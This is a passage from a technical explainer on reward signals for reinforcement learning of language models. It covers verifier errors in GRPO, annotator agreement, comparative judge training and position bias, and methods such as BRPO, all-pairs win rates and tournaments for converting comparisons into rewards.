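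Verifier errors have their strongest effect in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. The answers in such a group should all get the same reward and produce no update. With a 2% false positive rate, there is about an 8% chance that the verifier passes at least one of four wrong answers, and if it passes just one, that answer receives an advantage of +1.73. With a 10% false negative rate, there is a 34% chance that it accepts some of four right answers and rejects others, and if it rejects just one, that answer receives −1.73. Discarding groups whose rewards are all the same doesn't help, because the error has made the rewards differ.

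Experimental evidence on this is limited. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on mathematics problems, using each of five verifiers as the source of reward, and tested the resulting policies on three mathematics benchmarks. The policies trained with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B as the verifier improved significantly. These verifiers have error rates of 5.2% and 8.0% on VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues warn that a weak verifier may leave the policy worse than before training. The weakest they tried was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with an error rate of 39%.

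The experiment supports the common-sense view that better verifiers train better policies, but it doesn't show which kind of error harms the policy, because each of the five verifiers makes both kinds and they also differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would start with an accurate verifier, flip a chosen share of its verdicts in one direction only, and retrain the policy for each share and direction.

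In StepFun's ablation, using gpt-oss-120b as the verifier instead of Math-Verify improved the policy by only about 2%, even though gpt-oss-120b makes far fewer errors on VerifyBench. The policy may have learned to write its answers in forms that Math-Verify can parse, which would have made false negatives rarer as training went on. Or most of the training questions may have had simple numerical answers, where the gap between the two verifiers is smallest. StepFun's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

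### What a right answer can hide

Even a perfect verifier only checks the final answer. Pan and colleagues explain that its reward is zero at every token until the response ends, so it doesn't show which steps were good. If a solution contains two sign errors that cancel out, GRPO makes both errors more probable along with the rest of the solution. Such errors aren't rare. Pan and colleagues cite research that found many inconsistencies and factual errors in the reasoning that language models write.

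Errors outside the answer, like the invented details about the bridge in the earlier example, don't affect the reward either, and nor do clarity and tone. Suppose two responses in a group give the right answer, but one is a clear explanation and the other is half-finished sentences in two languages. Both get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the clear one. If muddled reasoning reaches the right answer slightly more often, training will favour it. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy slows this down, but it doesn't reward clear writing.

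Developers can add checks to cover some of these gaps. Tencent, for example, combines its reward scores with penalties for repetition. StepFun goes further and instructs its verifier to check each step of the reasoning. But the verifier has a reference only for the answer, so it must judge the steps from its own knowledge, much as Qwen3-32B had to when Yan and colleagues removed its reference. The instruction can also create new false negatives, because a policy that uses a valid method the verifier doesn't recognize will get 0 for a right answer.

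## Training a model to compare two responses

A language model can compare two responses without being trained for the task, but it may judge writing poorly. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,036 pairs of Chinese texts, including essays, stories and workplace copy. Its choice matched the preference label for 53.0% of the pairs, little better than chance. Developers therefore train comparative reward models. They collect pairs of responses with the better one labelled, teach a language model to write verdicts in a fixed form, and often then use reinforcement learning to favour verdicts that match the labels.

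### Preference pairs and annotator agreement

The training pairs should resemble the responses that the judge will later compare. For its comparative model, Tencent sampled responses from several checkpoints (saved versions) of Hunyuan-TurboS itself. Human annotators picked the better response in each pair, producing about 200,000 labels. Tencent also trained the judge on the same pairs with the left and right responses swapped, so that it couldn't do well by favouring one side.

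*Hunyuan-TurboS* puts agreement between annotators above 93%, presumably meaning that two annotators picked the same response in more than 93% of pairs. If each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For two annotators to agree 93% of the time, $p$ must be about 0.96, which means about four readers in a hundred would dissent on a typical pair. That is believable when one response gets a fact wrong or ignores half the request, but it would be surprising for two competent stories about the locksmith who lost her keys. If 70% of readers prefer a comic version and 30% a melancholy one, two annotators will agree only 58% of the time.

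The average may hide the difference between these cases. If annotators all agree on 86% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 14%, overall agreement is 93%. Tencent's comparative model handles factual questions as well as fiction, so agreement on fiction could be far below the published figure. Tencent also calls its labels "high-confidence", which may mean it discarded pairs that annotators disagreed on.

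Discarding contested pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also changes whose taste they represent. Suppose three annotators judge each of many pairs like the comic and melancholy stories, and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones. The share of kept labels that favour the comic version is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 93\%$$

Thirty percent of readers preferred the melancholy version, but only 7% of the remaining labels record that preference. A judge trained on those labels would learn that comic stories are simply better.

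High agreement among annotators is good evidence that the labels are correct when one response is better, but when tastes differ, it may only show that the annotators have similar backgrounds, that they were instructed what to value, or that someone removed the difficult pairs. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of stories at Alibaba, and acknowledge in *Rewarding Creativity* that it reflects the preferences of their particular annotators. They also cite research that found low agreement among people who evaluate creative writing. A developer could at least publish agreement separately for each type of task, and keep contested pairs with a record of how the votes split.

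Disagreement among readers also limits a judge's measured accuracy. If readers split 70 to 30 on each pair and a single annotator labels it, a judge that always picks the more popular response will match the label only 70% of the time.

### Alibaba's Writing-Zero judge

Jia and colleagues, also at Alibaba, published a more detailed recipe than Tencent's. They had about 200,000 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They trained a scalar reward model on the full set, rescored the writing pairs with it, and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred response scored highly and well above the other.

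This filter probably removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes pairs with subtle differences. And it can pass on the scalar model's faults. If that model scores long responses too highly, for example, the filter is more likely to remove pairs in which the annotator rightly preferred the shorter one.

The judge's prompt contains some general principles of good writing, and the judge adds principles for the particular request and the two responses. It then writes a critique based on all of these and gives each response a score between 0 and 10, such as 6.5 and 6.0. The response with the higher score wins. Unlike a pointwise scorer, the judge sees both responses when it chooses the scores, so a 6.5 in one pair doesn't mean the same as a 6.5 in another.

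Jia and colleagues adapted this format from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, whose judge can score one response or several at once. They restricted their judge to pairs and found this made training simpler and the comparisons more accurate.

They started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no post-training and so first needed examples to imitate. They took 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, put each pair in both orders, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the principles, critique and scores. They kept a pair only if Claude's scores favoured the labelled response in both orders. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on the remaining 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples counting both orders. Random guessing would pass this test on a quarter of the pairs, so some of the remaining critiques may support choices that were right only by luck.

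### Rewards for correct verdicts

In the next stage, Jia and colleagues improved the fiction judge with GRPO, so here the judge is the policy being trained. It writes several critiques of the same pair, and the reward for each critique comes from a simple check of whether its scores agree with the preference label, which serves as the reference answer.

The accuracy reward is 1 if the response labelled as better gets the higher score, −1 if it gets the lower one, and 0 for a tie. A separate format reward is 1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. Once all the critiques in a group have valid scores, they all get the same format reward, so it no longer affects their advantages.

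Jia and colleagues also reduce the accuracy reward when the judge is right by only a small margin. If $S_c$ is the score of the chosen response (the one the label prefers) and $S_r$ the score of the rejected one, a correct verdict with a gap below 2 earns

$$R_{\text{acc}}=\frac{S_c-S_r}{2}$$

Scores of 6.5 and 6.0 therefore give a reward of $0.5/2=0.25$. The table shows four possible critiques of one pair, with their accuracy rewards and the advantages GRPO would compute from those rewards.

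| Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 5.0 | 1 | +1.31 |
| 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.25 | +0.26 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 5.0 | 7.0 | −1 | −1.49 |

The rule is meant to make the judge more sensitive to fine differences between responses, but it encourages the judge to exaggerate them because a wrong verdict gets −1 however small the gap in scores. If response A has a 60% chance of being the one labelled better, given the judge's evidence, scoring it higher by 2 points gives an average reward of $0.6-0.4=+0.20$, while scoring it higher by 0.5 gives $0.6\times0.25-0.4=-0.25$. The wide gap does better at any probability, so the rule doesn't reward the judge for reserving narrow gaps for close pairs, and the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much better one response is. Writing-Zero avoids this problem when it trains its writing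 model, because that reward depends only on which score is higher.

### Position bias

A judge may prefer a response partly because it comes first or second in the prompt. The standard test for this bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should choose the same text both times, but a strongly biased one will often choose the same position.

When Claude wrote the examples for Writing-Zero, it gave the higher score to the response shown first about 60% of the time. The model fine-tuned on the filtered examples tended to favour the response shown second. A judge therefore doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's bias, and removing inconsistent examples doesn't guarantee a balanced judge. The bias is worth measuring again after each stage of training.

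Reinforcement learning corrected most of the imbalance. The chosen response came first in half of the training pairs, so a judge could not increase its reward by always favouring one position. The share of verdicts for the response shown first moved towards 50%, but it still varied between training batches.

To reduce this variation, Jia and colleagues weight the advantages of correct verdicts according to how the current batch's verdicts split between the two positions. Suppose that 60 of 100 verdicts favour the response shown first and 40 favour the one shown second. The advantage of a correct verdict is then multiplied by $40/50=0.8$ if it favours the first response and by $60/50=1.2$ if it favours the second. The judge therefore learns more from correct verdicts that go against the batch's bias. With this weighting, the share of verdicts favouring each position varied visibly less between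 batches.

A judge can choose each position half the time and still have position bias, because it might favour the first position in some close pairs and the second in others. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the labelled response in both orders. *ConsistRM*, a paper from Baidu, applies this measure to three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

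| Judge | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.6 | 69.7 |
| Trained on human labels | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| Trained with ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 |

The two trained judges score almost the same when each pair is shown in only one order. When a judge has to be right in both orders, the one trained on human labels loses 8.6 points, nearly as much as the untrained model, while the ConsistRM judge loses 6.1. Even the best of the three therefore gets a substantial number of pairs right in only one order.

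A developer can also run a trained judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes a bias towards the first or second response from the final result, but it doubles the computation and leaves the tied pairs undecided.

### Fixed verdicts and the limits of voting

Training Writing-Zero's judge became slower as the judge improved. A pair gives GRPO almost no training signal when its critiques are all right or all wrong, so Jia and colleagues discarded such pairs and sampled more to fill each batch. Late in training they were discarding over 95% of pairs, so they had to generate critiques for more than twenty pairs to get one they could use. They stopped early because of the slowdown. Accuracy on their test set hadn't clearly levelled off, and they believe further training would have produced a better judge.

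A drop rate this high means the judge almost always repeats its verdict on a training pair. With groups of eight critiques, for example, the judge must reach the same verdict in about 99.4% of its attempts for a pair to produce a unanimous group 95% of the time. But on the 1,036 new creative-writing pairs, the finished judge was right only 57.5% of the time. The filtering may have contributed to both results, since pairs with a large gap in quality are easier to learn and the judge learns less from them about close cases. Training a second judge on pairs chosen at random from the original 30,000 would test this.

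A trained judge can also decide by majority vote, voting several times on the same pair of responses, as the judges of Mahan and colleagues did. With eight votes, the accuracy of the Writing-Zero judge rose from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing, and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday writing such as messages to friends and social media posts. Eight votes take about eight times as much computing as one.

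The gain is small because the eight votes tend to share the same mistakes. If the judge had a 57.5% chance of being right on every pair and each vote were independent, eight votes with ties broken at random would be right about 66% of the time. Voting can remove mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a consistent preference for ornate prose over the plain prose that readers like, because the ornate response will win all eight votes.

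Jia and colleagues also tried two votes per comparison while training a writing model. The model's score on their own test rose only from 3.84 to 3.86.

Voting can work better with other judges. In the ConsistRM experiments, the judge built on Qwen3-4B improved steadily as the number of votes rose to sixteen, and eventually matched a model with twice as many parameters. The untrained Qwen3-4B improved unevenly with voting, and the version trained on human labels improved reliably but only slightly.

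### Labels from screenwriters and from other models

Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for Li and colleagues but gave no reasons. The teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then analysed each pair in both orders. About 1,400 pairs passed the test used in Writing-Zero, which requires both verdicts to match the human label, and these became examples for fine-tuning. Instead of discarding the rest, which Gemini got wrong in at least one order, Li and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning, which requires only a label and lets the judge model generate its own reasons.

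This is a sensible use of expensive labels. The pairs that Gemini got wrong include those where its choices don't match the screenwriters' taste, so these are the pairs that can teach a new judge something Gemini hasn't learned.

Li and colleagues then added pairs without human labels. They kept a pair if several strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all picked the same story in both orders. These labels cost little, but they reinforce preferences the models already share. An appendix to the paper describes the training somewhat differently, with human judgments used for fine-tuning and the models' shared choices used for reinforcement learning. If the appendix is right, the screenwriters' most informative labels may have had little influence.

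The judge also weights its rewards by confidence, which Li and colleagues measure by how evenly the model spread its probability across possible next tokens while writing. A critique counts as confident if this spread is no wider than the batch median. The rewards are as follows.

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Unsure | +1.5 | −1.0 |

As a side effect, unanimous groups can still produce updates. Suppose all four critiques of a pair are correct, two of them confident and two unsure. The mean reward is 1, so the unsure critiques get an advantage of +0.5 and the confident ones −0.5 (Li and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation). This avoids the lack of updates that stalled Writing-Zero's training, but it has the odd effect of making the judge less likely to write a confident critique that was correct. Li and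 colleagues intend the low reward to stop the judge from overlearning pairs it has already mastered. Human evaluators preferred their full system's stories to those of a version with equal weights in 58.9% of comparisons, though this doesn't show how the weights affected the judge alone.

The largest version of the judge, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the screenwriters on 63.1% of 500 test pairs after fine-tuning and on 68.3% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 60.0%. A test of this size has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the judge's lead over Gemini after reinforcement learning is probably real. Whether 68.3% is a good result depends on how often the screenwriters would agree with one another. If two of them would agree on only 70% of the pairs, more training on such labels could improve the judge only slightly, but if they would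 agree on 95%, it could still improve a lot.

### Training a judge on its own verdicts

ConsistRM rewards the judge without using human labels as the correct answers. For each pair, the judge writes eight critiques. The training program counts a verdict for the first response as −1 and for the second as +1, then averages the eight verdicts. It adds the average of the labels it assigned to the same pair earlier in training, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. If the total is zero, the judge gets no reward for that pair.

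Suppose five of the eight critiques favour the first response and three favour the second, giving an average of −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25 and the new label favours the second response, despite the current majority. The three critiques that agree with this label get a reward of 1 and the other five get −1. Critiques that match the label also get a bonus of 0.1 if their wording is among the most similar to the rest of the group.

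Across five general benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9% before training, 72.5% after training on human labels and 73.5% after training with ConsistRM. Without the earlier labels, the average fell to 70.4%, slightly worse than with no training, perhaps because nothing then stopped a temporary majority from reinforcing itself. Over 320 training steps, the share of generated labels that matched the human ones rose from 80.25% to 91.5%.

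The method still uses human labels to filter the training data. Before training, the Baidu researchers removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. This directs training towards pairs that are difficult for the model, but a developer with unlabelled pairs couldn't apply the filter in the same way.

The method is also less promising for fiction than the benchmark results suggest. Training a judge on its own verdicts can make it more consistent and help it apply its existing knowledge more reliably. But if it favours sentimental endings and readers don't, nothing in the training will correct that preference, and its stored labels will favour such endings more strongly with each pass.

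### Criteria for each prompt

A judge's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as its labels. A fixed list of criteria suits some requests badly. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to write criteria for each prompt and then compare the two responses against them. The criteria might include atmosphere and a plot twist for a frightening story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card.

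The judge derives the criteria from the prompt alone, whereas Writing-Zero's judge writes its specific principles after seeing both responses. A judge that has seen the responses can account for differences that are hard to predict from the prompt, such as one response telling its story entirely through a locksmith's invoices. However, it can also favor one response first and then choose principles that justify that preference, which is harder when the criteria come first.

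Wei and colleagues trained the judge on about 43,000 pairs of English stories and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings, swapping the order of the responses half the time. They used only supervised fine-tuning. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 80.7% on LitBench, the source of the English pairs, up from 68.8% before fine-tuning. A version with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 72.8%, above GPT-4.1 at 70.2%.

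Wei and colleagues describe these scores as agreement with proprietary AI judges, but they also say that experts annotated LitBench's preferences. If the first description is right, 80.7% measures how often the judge agrees with other models, and it can't be compared with the storytelling judge's 68.3% agreement with screenwriters. The comparison with an untrained model also doesn't show how much the criteria helped. To measure that, Wei and colleagues would have to train a second judge on the same pairs with one fixed list of criteria.

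### Broad and deep reasoning

Written reasoning takes extra computing, so developers want to know when it helps. Tencent built a version of its comparative model that uses written reasoning and found it markedly more accurate on multi-step problems. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study which kind of reasoning suits which task. They distinguish broad reasoning, which considers many qualities of a response, from deep reasoning, which examines a few thoroughly.

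To make examples of broad and deep reasoning, the researchers first split a judge's reasoning into small units. Each unit contains a principle such as clarity, an assessment of the two responses on that principle, and a verdict. For broad reasoning, they sample several critiques of a pair, merge their units, and drop duplicates and the rarest principles. For deep reasoning, a model first solves the task, then uses its solution to reassess the responses on up to three principles. On a math problem, the judge in effect writes its own reference answer before comparing the responses, which helps only if that answer is right.

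The Mix-GRM judge learns from broad examples on subjective tasks and deep examples on objective ones. It starts from Qwen3-8B-Base and is trained on 9,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning (RL) on another 21,000 pairs, with a reward only for the correct verdict. The table compares its average accuracy (in percent) across five benchmarks, before and after RL, with that of judges trained on a single type of reasoning.

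| Reasoning in the examples | Subjective, before RL | Objective, before RL | Subjective, after RL | Objective, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Matched to the task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, broad reasoning helps on subjective tasks and hurts on objective ones, while deep reasoning does the opposite, which fits the theory. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the wrong kind of reasoning for a task directly lowers accuracy.

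After reinforcement learning, only broad reasoning on objective tasks scores below unstructured reasoning, by 4.9 points. The judge that learned only deep reasoning improves by 5.1 points on subjective tasks and catches up with the judge that learned only broad reasoning. A developer who could prepare only one kind of example would therefore do better with deep reasoning, at least on these benchmarks. Matching the reasoning to the task still gives the best results, but it beats deep reasoning alone by only 1.6 points on subjective tasks and 1.0 on objective ones.

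Much of the benefit on objective tasks also disappears if a developer already uses a consistency reward model for them. The comparative judge then handles mainly subjective prompts, where the relevant gain is Mix-GRM's 3.7-point improvement over unstructured reasoning.

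## Turning comparisons into a training reward

A comparative judge only ranks two responses, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for each response in the group. A developer therefore has to decide which responses to compare, how many comparisons to run, and how much a win should count.

### A fixed reference

The simplest method is to compare every response with the same stored response. The comparison tests whether the new response is better, so the stored one doesn't have to be correct or even especially good.

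In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the judge outputs a confidence score for the policy's response beating the reference. StepFun converts this score into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. If the score behaves like a difference between two Bradley-Terry scores, a score of 0 gives a reward of 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. StepFun encourages this behaviour by training the judge with a loss similar to a scalar reward model's.

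StepFun controls length by penalizing the confidence score before converting it to a reward. A penalty of 1 would cut the reward from 0.88 to 0.73 for a response that scores 2, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 for one that scores 4. The penalty therefore has the least effect on responses that already win easily, and these become more common as training goes on.

A second model, MetaRM, checks the judge's reasoning during training and lowers the judge's reward when it reaches the right preference through faulty logic. Over 200 training steps, the judge trained with this check beat the one trained without it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

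Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRC* that verdict probabilities can make poor rewards when a judge reasons before its verdict. After writing three paragraphs in favour of response A, the judge will almost certainly name A, whether A was slightly or much better, so the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when they trained policies on its verdict probabilities. StepFun's loss may avoid some of this problem because it trains the confidence score directly.

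A fixed reference also becomes too easy to beat. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a group in which every response wins produces no update. The table shows how often groups of eight produce no update, including the rare groups in which every response loses.

| Chance that a response beats the reference | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
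| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Win rates delay this problem, because rewards of 0.94 and 0.96 still differ. GRPO would scale that small difference up into full-sized advantages. StepFun instead trains with a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, and computes the advantage as the reward minus the prediction, so small differences stay small. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to its reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03, so learning slows as the policy gets further ahead of the reference.

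### References that get harder to beat

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the reference response as the policy improves. For each writing prompt, they collect one response from the initial policy and one from each of four stronger models, and a judge ranks the five by quality. The policy is first compared with the weakest response. Once it beats that reference, it is compared with the next better one when the prompt comes up again. A win earns a reward of 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.

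The policy moves up to the next reference after a single win and never moves back down. A policy with a 20% chance of beating a reference will pass it after five attempts on average, so one lucky verdict can move it up to a reference it rarely beats. Requiring several wins would make promotion more reliable.

Lei and colleagues always place the policy's response second in the judge's prompt. They expect the judge to favour the first position, so the policy has to write a better response to win, and they avoid judging each pair in both orders. The handicap is the same for every response in the group, so it mainly makes wins rarer. But this arrangement relies on the judge favouring the first position. The fine-tuned judge for Writing-Zero initially favoured the second, and with such a judge the policy would win some comparisons because of its position rather than its quality.

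Lei and colleagues tested how strong a fixed reference should be by training a 7-billion-parameter model against several sets of references and scoring the results on the WritingBench benchmark.

| Source of the references | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier responses | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available response to each prompt | 82.51 |

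Training against the best responses made the model worse. Lei and colleagues explain that the policy won too rarely at first, which made learning unstable. They also report that the policy's own responses soon became too easy to beat, but this barely affected the final score. Training against those responses and training against Qwen-Plus's gave final scores that differed by 0.18, which is less than the variation between evaluation runs.

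Replacing references during training gave an average of 84.49 across three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.83 for a schedule fixed in advance and 83.41 for no schedule. The model scored 82.17 before training, so training without a schedule produced more than half of the total gain. The 0.66-point lead over the fixed schedule is uncertain, since the two averages have standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.54.

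Lei and colleagues also compared their reward with pointwise scores, which reached 84.50 on WritingBench, against 86.98 for comparisons. However, the pointwise judge had no reference response, so some of the difference may come from seeing a good response rather than from comparing two. Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge made little difference, changing the three-benchmark average from 84.49 to 84.30.

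### A random member of the group

The reference can also come from the policy's own group of responses. In bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), the algorithm that trained Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues pick one response at random as the reference and have the judge compare it with the group. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it scores higher than the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise. BRPO doesn't subtract a mean from these values or divide them by a standard deviation.

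The reference comes from the current policy, so it improves whenever the policy does. Jia and colleagues first considered using a strong response from an earlier round, but found that the policy soon surpassed it.

A random reference can be unusually good or bad, in which case nearly every response loses or wins. BRPO discards a group when the absolute value of its summed scores, divided by the group size, is above 0.6. In a group of 16, 13 wins and 3 losses sum to 10, and $10/16=0.625$, so BRPO discards the group. With 12 wins and 4 losses, the result is 0.5, so BRPO keeps it.

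Even if the judge ranked all 16 responses perfectly, this filter would discard an average of 7 in 16 groups, or 44%. The randomly chosen reference would produce a lopsided result whenever it was one of the four best or three worst responses (counting the reference as losing to itself). Picking another reference from the same group would require 15 more comparisons but keep the 16 responses.

Jia and colleagues claim that BRPO's advantages average zero, so they skip normalization. A group of four strictly ranked stories shows when the claim is true.

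| Story used as the reference | Advantages of the other three | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Best | −1, −1, −1 | −3 |
| Second | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Third | +1, +1, −1 | +1 |
| Worst | +1, +1, +1 | +3 |

The four rows together sum to zero, although no single row does. The claim therefore holds on average over many random references, provided the judge never declares a tie or scores the reference against itself.

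Jia and colleagues, however, describe comparing the reference with every response in the group, which would include the reference itself. Since a response can't beat itself, the reference would get −1 for that comparison, and the average advantage in a group of 16 would fall to −1/16. With a strict ranking, the filter cancels this bias because it removes four references that produce mostly losses and only three that produce mostly wins.

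Ties have a larger effect, since BRPO treats them as losses. If 10% of comparisons are ties, the other responses average −0.1. Requiring a win in every vote lowers the average further. When two responses are equally good and the judge votes twice at random, the challenger wins both votes only 25% of the time, so its average advantage is −0.5. Jia and colleagues leave open whether split votes should earn 0 instead of −1, which would bring the average in this example back to zero.

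If the average advantage is negative because the same amount was subtracted from every advantage, the expected update doesn't, in theory, change, although the subtraction adds noise. But responses that resemble many of their rivals tie more often, so BRPO penalizes them more than their quality warrants.

The larger weakness is that each response's advantage depends on a single comparison. In the four-story example, the second-best story gets −1 whenever the best one is the reference. Averaged over the references each could face, the four stories get +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, from best to worst. BRPO therefore ranks them correctly over time, but from any one group the policy learns only which stories beat a randomly chosen reference.

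The experiments don't isolate BRPO's contribution, because Jia and colleagues compared BRPO plus their comparative judge with GRPO plus a scalar reward model. They also didn't have enough computing power to test different settings, such as other values for the 0.6 threshold.

### Comparing every pair

The judge can instead compare every response with every other. Each response's reward is then its win rate, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, define for a group of $N$ as

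$$\text{Score}_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

The sum is the number of other responses that response $i$ beats. To reduce position bias, the judge scores each pair in both orders and adds the two scores before picking the winner. Four strictly ranked responses get rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as in the earlier example of four stories.

Using more comparisons reduces the effect of chance verdicts. A response that beats each rival with a probability of 60% gets a negative advantage 40% of the time from a single comparison, as in BRPO. If it faces 15 rivals and the verdicts are independent, it loses most of its comparisons only about 21% of the time. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 comparisons, eight times as many as BRPO uses. As with voting, the gain will be smaller if the judge's mistakes share a cause.

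Win rates measure how many rivals a response beats, but not by how much. Suppose two stories are excellent and almost equal, and a third is poor. If the judge slightly prefers one of the excellent stories, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. GRPO then gives the second excellent story an advantage of zero, as if it were halfway between the best and the worst. If the judge chose randomly between the two excellent stories, each would average 0.75 over many groups, but if it always preferred the same one, their rewards would stay at 1 and 0.5.

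### Tournaments

A knockout tournament ranks a group with fewer comparisons. Finding a winner among 16 responses takes only 15 matches, since each match eliminates one response. However, a good response may lose early. In a random draw, the second-best response lands in the same half as the best 7 times in 15, so it loses before the final even if the judge is perfect. It meets the best in the first round 1 time in 15, and then ties with the weakest response in the ranking.

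Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba developed ArenaRL for agents that plan trips or write research reports, and designed its tournament to keep the strongest responses from meeting early. They generate one response by always taking the policy's most probable next token, then compare the other responses with it to get a rough ranking, which seeds the tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed in the first round. Responses eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores. For 16 responses, the seeding takes 15 comparisons and the tournament another 15.

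According to Zhang and colleagues, this tournament method estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing every pair. They measure accuracy against the all-pairs ranking, so the result shows that the tournament closely reproduces the judge's own ranking with fewer comparisons, but not that the ranking is right.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) run several tournaments with random draws instead of a single seeded one. A judge reads the responses in small groups and uses a rubric to pick the winners, which each get a point and advance. After the last tournament, they rescale the points so that the lowest total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They add a separate point for following the required format, which has no effect on GRPO when every response follows the format.

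In one tournament of eight responses played in pairs, the winner gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. The rescaled rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83. Half the group gets the same negative advantage, including any good response that lost to a better one in the first round. Running more tournaments separates these responses, because the draw changes each time.

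Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, sampling eight reports per prompt. The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for such reports, after one and two passes through the training data. In the version with groups of four, two reports advance from each group.

| Comparison method | Tournaments | Judge calls per prompt | Score after pass 1 | Score after pass 2 |
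|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | (none) | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Groups of two | 1 | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Groups of two | 2 | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Groups of two | 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Groups of two | 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Groups of two | 8 | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four | 1 | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Groups of four | 2 | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Groups of four | 3 | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
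| Groups of four | 4 | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Groups of four | 8 | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Most of the tournament settings beat the all-pairs method by the end of the second pass, but scores don't rise consistently with the number of tournaments, as they should if more tournaments made the reward more accurate. With groups of four, going from two tournaments to three lowers the final score by 7.6 points, and adding a fourth recovers 4.3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the best setting depends on the stage of training. But each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may be largely due to chance.

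The reported gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline should be 4.38. The 4.52 figure compares a score of 55.09 with the all-pairs score of 50.57, but another baseline, GDPO, which scores each report separately against the rubric, reached 50.71. The score of 55.09 is also the best result from ten tournament settings. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the reports both during training and in these tests, so the policies may have learned to write reports that score well with that judge in particular.

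### Rankings and preference cycles

Comparing every pair may not produce a ranking at all. A judge could prefer story A to B for its plot, B to C for its dialogue, and C to A for its ending. This is a preference cycle, and the conversions deal with it differently:

- With win rates, each story has one win and one loss. All three get the same reward, so GRPO makes no update.
- With BRPO, the random reference decides. If A is the reference, C gets +1 and B gets −1.
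- In a knockout, the draw decides. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, A wins the tournament.

Wang and colleagues' method, RRC, removes cycles from the comparisons before calculating rewards. It has the judge compare each pair several times and records the votes, then looks for the ranking that agrees with the most votes (the Kemeny rule). Finding that ranking is slow for large groups, so RRC approximates it by accepting results in order from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would create a cycle.

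Suppose A beats B by 5 votes to 0, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The method keeps the first two results, which together place A above C, and discards the third. Each response's reward is the number of rivals ranked below it, so A, B and C receive 2, 1 and 0, and their advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

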